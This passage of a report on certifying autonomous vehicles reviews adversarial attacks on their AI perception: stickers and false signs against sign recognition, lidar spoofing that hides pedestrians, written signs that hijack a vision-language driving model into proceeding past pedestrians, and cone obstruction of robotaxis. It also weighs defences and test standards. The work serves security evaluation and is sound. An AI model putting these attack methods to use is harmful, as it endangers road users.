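| 2 detections, then 3 misses, repeated | Runs the sign | Runs the sign |

In the second row, the first car accepts the sign at frame 4 and drops it at frame 26. In the third, neither car gets four consecutive detections. The attack success rate per frame is 60% throughout.

### Four cars on sale

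Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the first large test of such attacks on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four cars. The paper doesn't identify each car, but says they were four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

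The team reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the software, including one from Eykholt's group. Manufacturers keep their software secret, so the researchers designed the stickers against two public detectors and tested whether they also worked on the cars. Three attacks and two detectors gave six designs for each type of sign. The four cars had five recognition functions in total, giving 30 combinations of design and function.

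The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A researcher drove past each sign three times at 8 km/h, and an attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when it should have. The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the car that recognised both types of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar research models. The team told the manufacturers before publishing.

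The overall figure is more reliable than the individual ones. An attack that fails in all three attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, with 95% confidence. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every model sold by all five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four.

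### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the team parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for up to a minute. Then they drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars responded every time as if the sign were still there, for example by displaying a speed limit as they passed the empty spot. Ordinary trackers discard an object within about three seconds, but these cars stored the sign and its position until they had passed it.

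With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed during the whole approach, because one short lapse lets the car store the sign. An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once. The researchers turned this into two formulas. In simplified form, let $m$ be the number of intervals in the approach that are each long enough for the car to store a sign, and $x$ the attack's success rate in each interval. The chances of success for the whole approach are then

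$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{false sign}} = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

With five intervals and a 50% success rate in each, an attacker hides a real sign in 3% of approaches and makes the car store a false one in 97%. The team then applied its full formulas to one published method, tested on six unfamiliar research models. The version that hides a sign succeeded in 38.9% of frames but only 12.4% of approaches. The version that creates a false sign had a lower success rate per frame, but succeeded in 64.2% of approaches.

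The formulas treat each interval as independent. But a sticker that works in one second will probably work in the next, because the light and the software are the same. The formulas therefore probably make hiding a sign look harder than it is, and creating a false one look easier than it is.

The low speed may also have made the hiding attacks look weak. Suppose a car can read a sign from 45 metres and needs one second to store it, and an attack works in 90% of one-second intervals. At 40 km/h, the car has four intervals in which to store the sign, and the attack hides it in 66% of approaches. At 8 km/h, the speed used in the car park, the car has 20 intervals, and the attack hides the sign in only 12% of approaches.

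Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted all six designs and the one car the attacks fooled had it. Some attacks probably failed because the cars' detectors differ from the public ones. Maps didn't affect the results, since no map shows a temporary sign on a car park roof.

### Signs that aren't there

The formulas suggest that false signs are the greater danger, and a later test on commercial cars supports this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made images that people take for advertising or street art but that software reads as a traffic sign. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against the sign recognition of two production cars from two leading brands. In simulation, it caused a needless emergency stop in every run, while older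 methods never did.

This attack can also be harder to prevent on the road. An inspector can check a stop sign for stickers, but a false sign might be on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt.

Memory may not explain the 97%, because Ma's method also transfers better between different detectors than earlier methods do. In several tests in *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a detector read patterns carried by pedestrians as a stop sign much of the time, yet the simulated car didn't stop. The researchers don't yet know why. A later part of the software may therefore still reject a false sign that the detector accepts.

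Most of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen both worked on Shen's review, both of Wang's studies and Ma's study, so results from other groups are especially valuable. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), a separate group, tested three hiding attacks on an undefended detector in *AdROD*. The detector consistently found the altered stop sign from a distance and began to miss it only closer up, where it still detected it occasionally. A car that stores signs would have had time to store this one. This agrees with the earlier results but does not repeat the four-car test, because Wu's team used a research detector.

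### Defences and their side effects

Attacks on signs still work against newer classifiers. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested Eykholt's method on a real 35 mph sign, photographed from four distances, all under 5 metres. Four modern classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, which rose to 12 with the paper's defence.

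*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences on two tasks. The first was finding stop signs with YOLOv8, a widely used detector. The second was estimating the distance to the car ahead with the model from OpenPilot, a Level 2 system that drivers can install in ordinary cars. For the second task, the researchers altered the part of each recorded video frame that showed the car ahead.

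The strongest attack made a car within 20 metres seem 34.45 metres further away on average, so a car 15 metres ahead would appear to be almost 50 metres ahead. Three of the defences reduced this error to about 5 metres, but two of them made distant cars seem too close:

| Defence against the strongest attack | Average error, car 0–20 m ahead | Average error, car 60–80 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | +34.45 m | +8.49 m |
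| Blurring the image | +25.57 m | +2.20 m |
| Random resizing and added noise | +5.04 m | −21.25 m |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | +5.84 m | +1.47 m |
| Rebuilding the image with a generative model | +4.98 m | −3.77 m |

With random resizing, a car 70 metres ahead appears to be less than 50 metres away, which could make the system brake for no reason. Rebuilding the image takes one to two seconds per frame, and at 50 km/h a car travels 14 to 28 metres in that time. Training on a mixture of attacks looks best in this table and adds no delay. The model trained this way had one very large long-range error, −43.04 metres, with random noise. With the other three attacks, its average long-range error stayed below 1.5 metres.

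In the stop-sign tests, results from one attack were a poor guide to results from another. The attack that most damaged the distance estimate did the least damage to sign detection, and the detector still found 89% of the stop signs. It found 61% under a simpler attack and 63% under plain random noise. When Chen's team trained the detector only on attacks made with Eykholt's method, it found just 60% of signs under the simpler attack, compared with 95% after training on the mixture.

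All of Chen's figures come from pictures and recorded video. In a real car, an error in the estimated distance changes the car's speed, which changes what the camera captures next. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the gap between a component's errors and their effect on driving as a central reason for testing on moving hardware.

Wu's team tested its defence on an outdoor track and in a simulated car. The defence uses random numbers to generate up to ten slightly different detectors for each frame, so an attacker can't know exactly which ones the sign has to fool. Running all ten continuously cut the processing speed from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4. A faster version switches them on only when a tracked object suddenly vanishes. It ran at 13.9 frames a second during an attack, which was fast enough to stop the car safely at the sign,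 and the attack succeeded in 5.8% of frames outdoors. But this version works only if the ordinary detector has found the sign at least once.

### Scoring a frame, a sign or a braking car

A limit on the attack success rate needs a stated unit, because the choice between frames, recognised signs and stops can affect which cars pass. Suppose the limit is 10% of frames, and the car has five chances to store a sign. By the formulas above, a false sign that fools the detector 10% of the time has a 41% chance of entering the car's memory, so the limit would be far too lenient for false signs. It would also be far too strict for attacks that hide a real sign, since a car would fail if the attack succeeded in half the frames, even though it would still store the real sign in 97% of approaches.

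Counting frames is still useful to a manufacturer, which can test thousands of pictures in a day and see at which distances the detector is weak. The count should include only frames in which the detector finds the sign when it is unaltered. An outside tester may be unable to count frames, especially on an end-to-end system.

A tester can count recognised signs just by watching the dashboard, as in the four-car study. This method takes the car's memory into account and works on cars whose software is secret. But a car may display a stop sign and still drive past it, and a driverless car may have no display.

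A test that counts whether the car stops can be used on any design, but the result also depends on factors such as speed and braking. In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, at 56 km/h and with Apollo's tracker settings, an attack made the car run the stop sign in 20% of trials when the car braked at 3.4 m/s² and in none when it braked at 6 m/s². The rule would therefore have to fix the approach speed, and the tester would have to use the car's normal braking.

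It is also the slowest method, because each approach yields only one result. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails to stop in fewer than 10% of approaches, a tester needs 29 approaches in a row without a failure. The four-car team estimated that 30 runs for each of its 14 signs would take at least 10 hours per car, during which changing daylight would alter the effect of the stickers. An authority could reduce the work by using frame counts to find the most dangerous signs and then driving the car only at those.

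## False sensor signals, misleading text and deliberate obstruction

An altered stop sign suits a track test fairly well, because a tester can put it up and everyone agrees that the car should stop. Other attacks are harder to turn into a test. A laser aimed at a car's lidar changes nothing on the road, and its effect depends on the sensor model. A written message in front of the car may be a trick or a genuine instruction, so the correct response may be unclear. A person can make a robotaxi stand still by putting a traffic cone on it, but a collision test would give the stationary car a good score.

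### How lidar measures distance

A lidar fires short pulses of laser light in many directions and times the reflections. The light travels out and back, so the distance to an object is

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the time until the reflection arrives. A wall 30 metres away returns the pulse after 200 nanoseconds. Each reflection gives one point, and the software searches the resulting cloud of points for shapes such as cars and people.

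A basic lidar can't distinguish its own reflected light from another laser's light of the same wavelength. If a false pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point 15 metres away, even if nothing is there. Enough false points in the right shape can make the software detect a car that doesn't exist. An attacker can also overwhelm the real reflections, so that an object's points jump to wrong distances and the software no longer detects the object. People nearby can't see the attacker's laser light because it is infrared.

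Many newer lidars have features that make it harder to inject false points, although manufacturers added these features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another. Timing randomisation varies when the lidar fires, so an attacker can't predict it and the false points scatter. Pulse fingerprinting adds a recognisable pattern to the lidar's light, and the lidar rejects returns that lack it.

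### Nine lidars and a simulated crash

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine lidars dating from 2016 to 2021. Nearly all earlier research had used the oldest, the Velodyne VLP-16. Of the seven lidars in the main comparison, it was the only one on which an attacker could draw a chosen shape, such as the back of a car. On that lidar, however, the team added more than 6,000 false points, compared with about 200 in earlier work. A realistic car close ahead needs only about 2,000.

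The researchers then used their measurements to simulate the effect on detection software. A false car fooled five different detectors in 80% to 100% of cases without timing randomisation, which reduced the average to between 16% and 34%. The data used to train the software mattered as much as the sensor. When the team trained one detector on five different driving datasets, its average failure rate with randomised timing ranged from 10% to 100%.

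The versions most easily fooled into detecting a false car could recognise a car from as few as ten points. This helps a detector find a car that is mostly hidden behind a van, but also makes it accept a few scattered false points as a car. The same versions were the hardest to fool when the attacker tried to make a real car disappear. A requirement would have to test for both attacks, because a manufacturer could otherwise pass a test for false objects by making its software ignore sparse points, which would make real objects easier to hide.

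The team ran the Apollo driving software in a simulator to test whether hiding an object causes a crash. The car approached a stationary car at 40 km/h, and the attack began when the two were a set distance apart. The table gives the number of collisions in ten runs.

| Lidar | Attack starts at 10 m | At 15 m | At 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 (2016) | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| VLP-32c (2017) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
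| Helios (2021), randomised timing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| XT32 (2020), pulse fingerprinting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 40 km/h a car needs about 10 metres to stop with braking of 6 m/s², so it has already begun to brake when an attack starts at 10 metres. Timing randomisation, which worked well against false objects, gave no protection here. Pulse fingerprinting prevented every collision, although it had barely reduced the success of false-object attacks.

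### A pedestrian hidden at 60 km/h

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) described a new attack that overcomes fingerprinting by exploiting partial knowledge of the sensor's timing. The attack removed 96% of the points from the XT32 within a window wide enough to hide a car. Outdoors, it hid a real parked car from the detector 98% of the time for 15 seconds.

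The team also built equipment that tracks a moving car. On a closed private road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The attack started from about 110 metres away. No one had previously demonstrated an attack on a target moving faster than 5 km/h. The researchers tested the original attack on a lidar with randomised timing and the new one on a lidar with fingerprinting. The table shows how often the software missed the pedestrian. The attack figures come from the runs at 60 km/h.

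| Distance to the pedestrian | Randomised timing: no attack | Attack | Fingerprinting: no attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

The attack success rates are only meaningful when compared with the columns without an attack. The paper reports a 50% success rate for the new attack at 20 to 30 metres, but the software missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack, so the attack had no measurable effect at that range. This does little to protect the pedestrian, because a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs just over 31 metres to stop from 60 km/h, and both attacks hid the pedestrian completely at most distances beyond that.

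A person was driving in these runs, so the results show what the software detected, not how a self-driving car would have responded. To test that, the team used a small research vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable model of a large car when there was no attack, but drove into the model under attack. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the attack made it stop in front of a nonexistent wall and stay there until the attack ended.

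The collision happened at no more than 5 km/h, and the vehicle carried a 2017 lidar with neither of the newer protections. The researchers acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own defences. Before publishing, they warned companies that make Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. The experiment is still stronger evidence than the simulations, because a real laser changed a real vehicle's behaviour.

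### What a car can do once its lidar is blind

Hiding an object in this way resembles jamming and leaves a distinctive random pattern in the lidar data. Sato and colleagues think a car could detect this pattern fairly easily, but what the car should do next is less clear. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) points out that the jammed data are close to random noise, so software can't recover the scene from the points alone. The paper proposes rebuilding the scene from the sensor's fuller record of the light it receives, before that record is reduced to points.

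A simpler response is to slow down or stop. This prevents most collisions with a hidden pedestrian, but it also lets anyone with the equipment stop the car whenever they like.

### How far several sensors help

Many cars combine lidar with cameras and radar, so an attacker who deceives one may fail to deceive the car. How much this helps depends on how the software settles a disagreement. Suppose an attack fools the lidar 90% of the time and the camera 10% of the time, independently of each other:

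| The car brakes if | A real object goes unnoticed | A false object makes it brake |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects something | 9% | 91% |
| Both sensors detect something | 91% | 9% |

Real systems weigh the evidence more finely, but they can't avoid the trade-off completely. A manufacturer that says its car is safe because it has several sensors therefore also needs to show the results for both hidden and false objects.

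Adding more lidars helps less than adding a different kind of sensor. Lidars interfere with one another when they scan the same area, so probably only one covers each area. An attacker can also use more than one laser. Sato and colleagues expect cameras and radar to make a car more robust, but they consider the combination far from sufficient because Level 4 cars rely heavily on lidar and researchers have found ways to attack the other sensors too.

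Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, a report funded by the US Department of Transportation. They tested detectors that merge camera and lidar data into a single view from above, using altered images and objects in a simulator instead of lasers, and found that even these had "limited resilience". They also describe earlier work in which researchers designed a 3D-printed object that neither a camera nor a lidar could detect.

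These findings show that an authority shouldn't accept the number of sensors as evidence of robustness, though they come from research software and don't show how well any commercial robotaxi combines its sensors. Under UN Regulation 157, a single perception malfunction should not lead to a hazardous event, and a tester could check this by blinding one sensor at a time.

### Words that a driving model treats as instructions

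Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. One research system, DriveLM, answers a chain of questions, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead, before it chooses how to drive. Such a model may cope better with situations that its training data didn't include. But because it can read, it may also follow a written instruction that somebody has put in front of the camera.

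Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, call this command hijacking. In one example, somebody held up a sign reading "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing the street. DriveLM correctly decided to stop, but when the researchers changed only the sign's colours, it decided to go. Their method searches for the wording and appearance that work best together. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it assumes that the attacker can test signs on the model beforehand and knows the developer's instructions to it.

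| Where the team tested it | Task | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Tracking an object from a drone | 95.5% |
| Simulation | Driving (DriveLM) | 81.8% |
| Simulation | Emergency landing of a drone | 72.8% |
| Small real robotic vehicle | Driving | At least 87% |

The signs also worked on pictures that the researchers hadn't used to design them, and in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish. The robotic vehicle encountered them under varying light and from different angles, so the effect isn't confined to simulation. But the table gives the best results for each task, and none of the systems was a production car. In the driving simulation, an attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. This doesn't show that a complete car would have hit anyone.

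Text attacks affect only some designs. A conventional sign classifier chooses from a fixed list of sign types, so it cannot interpret a sentence on a poster. The attack matters more for models that reason in words. The UN working party has not yet decided whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. An outside tester can hold up a sign at a test track and watch what the car does without knowing which kind of model it contains.

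The bigger difficulty is deciding which text the car should obey. It can't ignore all text, because it has to obey a "Road closed" sign and may have to obey a handwritten board held up by a police officer after a crash. Human drivers judge who is giving the instruction and whether it makes sense. A specification that said only "the car must not follow misleading text" would leave the tester to decide which text is misleading.

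Some scenes avoid the problem because the right action doesn't depend on the sign. If people are on the crossing, the car must wait, even if a sign tells it to proceed. The tester would also have to include genuine instructions that the car must follow, since a manufacturer could otherwise pass by making the software ignore all writing.

### Robotaxis stopped by traffic cones

In 2023 an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping driverless cars in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The group was protesting against the city's use as a testing ground, ahead of a state vote on letting Cruise and Waymo expand their services. According to the local broadcaster KQED, a car with a cone on it stays where it is until someone removes the cone, and the group used the tactic dozens of times in a few months. Neither company told KQED why a cone disables its cars.

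The news site Mission Local described one evening when the protesters took 45 minutes to stop a Waymo and a Cruise, both in the middle of a street. In the protesters' experience, company staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes. According to Fortune (2023), Cruise said the protests had little effect on its fleet but risked causing congestion.

A car stopped this way passes any collision test, but it blocks a lane and may trap its passengers in a hostile place. Crowds have since done much more than obstruct cars with cones. Fortune (2024) reported that a crowd destroyed a Waymo in San Francisco in February 2024. In July 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) described a passenger left helpless while people vandalised the car.

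Obstruction has also spread to other cities. Police attribute about 30 incidents in Denver to one man since Waymo opened its service there in September 2026, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. The man blocks a robotaxi with his car, surrounds it with cones and throws eggs at it. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that the car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to drivers for a rival service.

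*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Waymo put the cost of the Denver incidents at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office did not bring charges, because it believed there was no crime without damage, but it was still looking for a legal way to stop the man. Waymo had previously sued two Bay Area residents, in 2024, according to the Denver newspaper Westword. But the law is a weak deterrent if trapping a car isn't clearly an offence, so regulators can't assume the police will deal with the problem.

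Tangermann explains that Waymo's cars treat cones as marking areas they must not enter, which is usually right. Westword reports that Waymo recalled around 3,800 vehicles in the summer of 2026 after several had driven into construction zones on motorways. A car that drove past cones more readily would be harder to trap with them but more likely to endanger road workers.

Stopped cars can cause serious disruption even when nobody attacks them. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that Waymos blocked junctions after the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, leaving some people stuck behind them for more than three hours. Barmann reports that the mayor contacted the state about it. An organised group might deliberately cause similar disruption by stopping many cars at once.

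A time limit for rescuing each car, such as Shanghai's 15 minutes for test vehicles, would be easy to measure, but a test that stopped only one car wouldn't show what happens when many are blocked at once. If protesters stopped 20 cars and the operator had four crews, each taking 15 minutes per rescue including travel, the last cars would stand in the road for 75 minutes. A test of obstruction therefore has to cover the operator's staff as well as the car, and state how many cars are blocked at once.

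### Cost, skill, detection and harm

These attacks differ so much that a single scale would rank them badly.

| | False lidar signals | Misleading text | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High | A printed sign, after trials on a model | A few traffic cones |
| Skill | Specialist | Moderate | None |
| Can people nearby notice it? | Hardly, as the light is invisible | Yes, though the sign may look harmless | Yes |
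| Can the car notice it? | Often, when the data look random | Only if it checks who is giving the instruction | Yes, but it may have no way out |
| Harm | Collision or needless braking | Depends on what the model controls | Blocked traffic, trapped passengers |
| Strongest evidence | Small research vehicle | Small robotic vehicle | Repeated incidents with robotaxis in service |

The most severe harm comes from the attack that is hardest to carry out. Sato and colleagues describe their equipment as costly, but see no major technical obstacle to using it on a public road. They also explain that although throwing a rock is cheaper, someone might attack the technology itself because doing so could damage a company's reputation. Obstruction does less harm each time but happens far more often, and a regulator that considered only the worst possible outcome would overlook it.

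The usual method of rating risks can also omit some attacks. The risk assessment by Pavlitska and colleagues covers software that receives only camera images. Its threats include flickering lights that slow the software down and objects with impossible shapes, which it rates as less feasible because monitoring could detect them. It does not cover lidar spoofing, written instructions or people in the road. That scope is reasonable for one study, but a manufacturer that copied the list of threats into its safety case would leave the same gaps.

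### How a list of test attacks goes out of date

A regulator writing a lidar test in 2020 would have checked whether a car ignores 200 false points, because the best published attack at the time could add about that many. Researchers had shown that attack on one model of lidar. Within a few years, Sato and colleagues could add 30 times as many points on the same model. On lidars with randomised timing, the test would have become too easy, because an attacker could no longer place the points in a chosen shape.

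A test updated with the 2024 results would have tried to hide a car from the lidar, and a vehicle using the XT32 with fingerprinting would have passed. The newer attack defeated that protection a year later, when the vehicle's approval would still have been valid.

Other attacks use a route that the test doesn't examine. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes disturbing a lidar's internal circuits with electromagnetic interference instead of laser light. According to the paper, this can work even on lidars that have undergone strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility, which checks that electronic devices don't accidentally disturb one another. Passing such a test is therefore poor evidence that a lidar can resist deliberate interference.

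Attacks can also target a vehicle's estimate of its own position, which many vehicles make by matching each lidar scan with earlier ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used false points to make this estimate drift, even in cities, where plentiful features normally keep it accurate. A test that counted missed pedestrians would not register the attack, since the car might detect every pedestrian while misjudging its own position. The paper also presents a defence that compares the lidar estimate with data from motion sensors, which such vehicles usually carry.

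Text attacks are newer still. There was no reason to include them in a list written for cars with conventional sign classifiers, but a manufacturer could later make those cars vulnerable by adding a vision-language model in a software update. The cone is likely to stay on any list longer because it doesn't depend on a particular sensor or model. It works because the car avoids driving into things, which every approved design will have to do.

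## Existing ways to test a system against an attacker

Makers of fingerprint readers and face-recognition software also face attackers who keep finding new tricks, and an industry programme tests their products against fakes and sets numerical pass marks. A vehicle regulator could borrow from that programme, from security audits of AI components, from mathematical proofs of robustness, or from audits of how a company manages its AI. None of these methods was designed for approving cars, and each leaves out something that vehicle approval would need to cover.

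### Fake fingers and faces

In a presentation attack, an attacker puts a fake in front of a sensor, such as a gelatin finger on a fingerprint reader. This is much like altering a road sign, because the attacker leaves the device alone and changes what its sensor picks up. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how laboratories test for these attacks and which error rates they report. iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters* explains that the rates depend on how much of the device the laboratory tests. If the laboratory tests only the part that detects fakes, it reports how often that part misclassifies fakes and real people. If it tests the whole device, it reports how often a fake gets the attacker in. Vehicle testers face a similar choice between counting misread frames and counting missed stops. iBeta, a test laboratory, added its own levels of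 difficulty, which limit the tester's time and expertise. The lowest level allows eight hours per subject or type of fake.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops passwordless login, sets the pass marks. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers biometric readers used for logging in and software that compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document. Accredited laboratories do the testing.

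FIDO groups fakes into "species", each made by one method, so fake fingers made from two gelatin recipes count as two species. It also sorts the species into levels. iBeta's *Biometrics ISO PAD and FIDO Comparison* (2022) describes these levels by the attacker's skill and the cost of materials. The laboratory chooses six species from the easier Level A and eight from Level B. It makes one fake of each species for each of 15 volunteers, 210 in all. It tries each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per species and 2,100 in total.

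| Product | Most successes allowed per species | Most allowed over all species |
|---|---|---|
| Login, lower levels | 15% (22 of 150) | No limit |
| Login, higher levels | 7% (10 of 150) | No limit |
| Remote face check | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) |

A product must meet the limit for every species, so its worst result decides whether it passes. Suppose one kind of mask fools a face checker in 60 of 150 attempts and the other 13 species never do. The average success rate is 2.9%, but the product fails because an attacker would use that mask. The standards include a measure for this, an accept rate "at the given attack potential" (the wording in the list of terms on nlfnorm.cz), which is the highest rate among the species that an attacker of a given strength could make.

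FIDO reached these limits gradually. A January 2018 draft allowed one species at each level to succeed in up to half of attempts, provided the others stayed below 20%. In 2020 FIDO set the limit at 7% for every species, and a year later it added the 15% level and raised the number of Level B species from six to eight. It added deepfake videos to the tests in 2023. ISO/IEC has followed the programme by making FIDO's requirements part of its test profile for mobile devices and raising the recommended minimum number of species from three to six.

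### What a vehicle test could take from FIDO

FIDO also measures how often a device accepts the wrong person by accident, and its strictest limit is one in 10,000. It warns that this figure "does not provide any information" about a dedicated attack, so it sets separate limits for accidents and attacks. Similarly, a car's record with snow-covered signs is poor evidence of how it will handle signs that an attacker has put stickers on.

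The programme prevents several ways of passing without being secure. A device could stop every fake by rejecting everybody, so FIDO also caps rejections of the rightful user at 5% or 7%, depending on the level. The manufacturer must keep the same settings throughout testing. If a product combines face and voice, the laboratory makes fakes of both and scores the combined decision, so a product gets no credit merely for having two sensors. At least four of the eight Level B species must be tailored to the product's technology, which requires access to the product and makes the test harder than a standard list would.

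The laboratory also has to show that its fakes are good enough. For example, it might confirm that a batch fools a similar device with no spoof detection. Without this check, a badly made fake would make every product look secure.

The percentages themselves would not suit a car. A 7% success rate is tolerable in a remote face check partly because the software must stop after five tries. If the tries are independent, an attacker still has about a 30% chance of passing the check. An altered stop sign has no such limit. If 1,000 cars pass it in a day and each has a 7% chance of failing to stop, about 70 will drive through.

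A face checker can also refuse access whenever its confidence is low, and FIDO doesn't count an attack as successful if the device fails to capture the fake. A real user who is refused only has to try again. A car that stops whenever its confidence is low may block a junction or be hit from behind, so a vehicle test couldn't treat every stop as a pass.

The sample is also fairly small. A device whose true acceptance rate for one species of fake is 10% has about an 11% chance of meeting the 7% limit for that species, even if the attempts are independent. They are not quite independent, because each fake is used ten times. Similarly, 15 altered signs approached ten times each would be better evidence than one sign approached 150 times.

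FIDO concentrates on attacks that need little expertise, and manufacturers receive the recipes well before the test. This is fair to manufacturers but lets them tune their products to the recipes. Another standard, from ISO/IEC (2020), includes both a test with maximum error rates and penetration testing, which is less predictable. In penetration testing, the evaluator varies the fakes to look for weaknesses and rates how strong an attacker would have to be to exploit them. A vehicle authority could use this to look for attacks newer than its list, though the result would depend more on the evaluator's skill.

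Some attackers skip the camera and feed a false picture straight into the software. For these injection attacks, FIDO requires only that the manufacturer document its protections and the laboratory check the document. UN Regulation 155 is stricter here because the authority tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle.

### A trial audit of a sign classifier

A spoof test examines the finished product, while an audit can also examine how the company developed it. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (2023), by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, proposes 50 requirements for auditing AI in vehicles. The team, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the car-parts supplier ZF and a testing company, argued that rules such as Regulation 155 and ISO 26262 don't address the weaknesses specific to AI. The requirements cover performance, robustness,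 explanation of decisions, monitoring and documentation. The paper grades each one by the risk levels of ISO 26262, so an auditor can demand more of software that steers the car than of software that only informs the driver.

The researchers tried three of the requirements on a traffic-sign assistant, which shows signs to the driver but doesn't control the car. They chose it from ten possible uses of AI because it was simple to build and attack. They trained a standard image classifier on 43 types of German sign. For each requirement, they set and justified any necessary limits, described the check, and decided whether the system passed or failed.

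| Requirement | How they checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy in simulated heavy rain, which had to exceed 90% | 79%, fail |
| The same requirement | Accuracy under a digital attack, with the same limit | 21%, fail |
| Training and test data are independent | Examination of the documentation, code and datasets | Pass |
| The model's decisions can be explained | Maps of the picture areas that most affected the answer, for 60 pictures of each sign type | Pass |

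The classifier misread 79% of the attacked pictures, although it met the other two requirements. Its data were properly separated, and its answers depended mainly on the centre of the sign, as they should. Meeting these requirements is a sign of competent development, but it did not make the classifier resistant to attack, and auditors who examined only such evidence would have passed it.

The 21% figure is not an estimate of the danger on the road. The attack altered the digital pictures directly, with a "perturbation budget" of 0.3. On the usual scale, this means every colour value could change by up to 30% of its full range, which a person would easily notice. The researchers also trained the classifier without the varied copies of pictures that developers often add to make a model more robust. They wrote that physical attacks are the larger threat and more important to test.

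The 90% limit was only an example, but it shows why an average is a poor pass mark. If the 43 types of sign were equally common in the test, a classifier could misread every picture of four types, including the stop sign, and still score 90.7%. FIDO's rule of scoring each species separately would prevent this if the regulator applied it to types of sign as well as types of attack.

The larger weakness is that somebody still has to choose the attack and the limit. Another auditor could have passed the same classifier under the same requirement by choosing a mild attack and a limit of 70%. Alagarswamy and colleagues left these choices to experts in each application. They planned to test complete systems and real hardware, and to develop the requirements into a formal technical guideline.

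### Whether the attack works in the tester's hands

An audit can also go wrong if the auditor can't carry out the attack properly. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked whether a security analyst could reproduce a published sign attack and whether it would still work when conditions changed. The attack method, GRAPHITE, computes a sticker pattern from full knowledge of the classifier and optimises it for many simulated views of the sign.

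Reproducing the sticker attack took considerable effort because the publication left out some settings and the researchers had to fix faults in the published code. Their version then succeeded in 75.4% of simulated views, close to the 77.5% reported for the original. But when they used a different set of views, success fell to 55.0%. The stickers were partly tuned to the conditions in which their designers had tested them.

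In another experiment, the researchers changed the simulated conditions one at a time and then together:

| Change to the sticker or picture | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Brighter picture | 35% |
| Different perspective | 23% |
| Sticker turned and its colours shifted, with changes in brightness, saturation and perspective | 7–18% |

They also printed stickers on office paper and put them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. A small change in the camera's angle could make the attack fail. Changes in lighting mattered less, although brightening the picture had halved the attack's success rate in simulation. The physical test was informal, but its disagreement with the simulation is a reason not to rely on simulated stickers alone.

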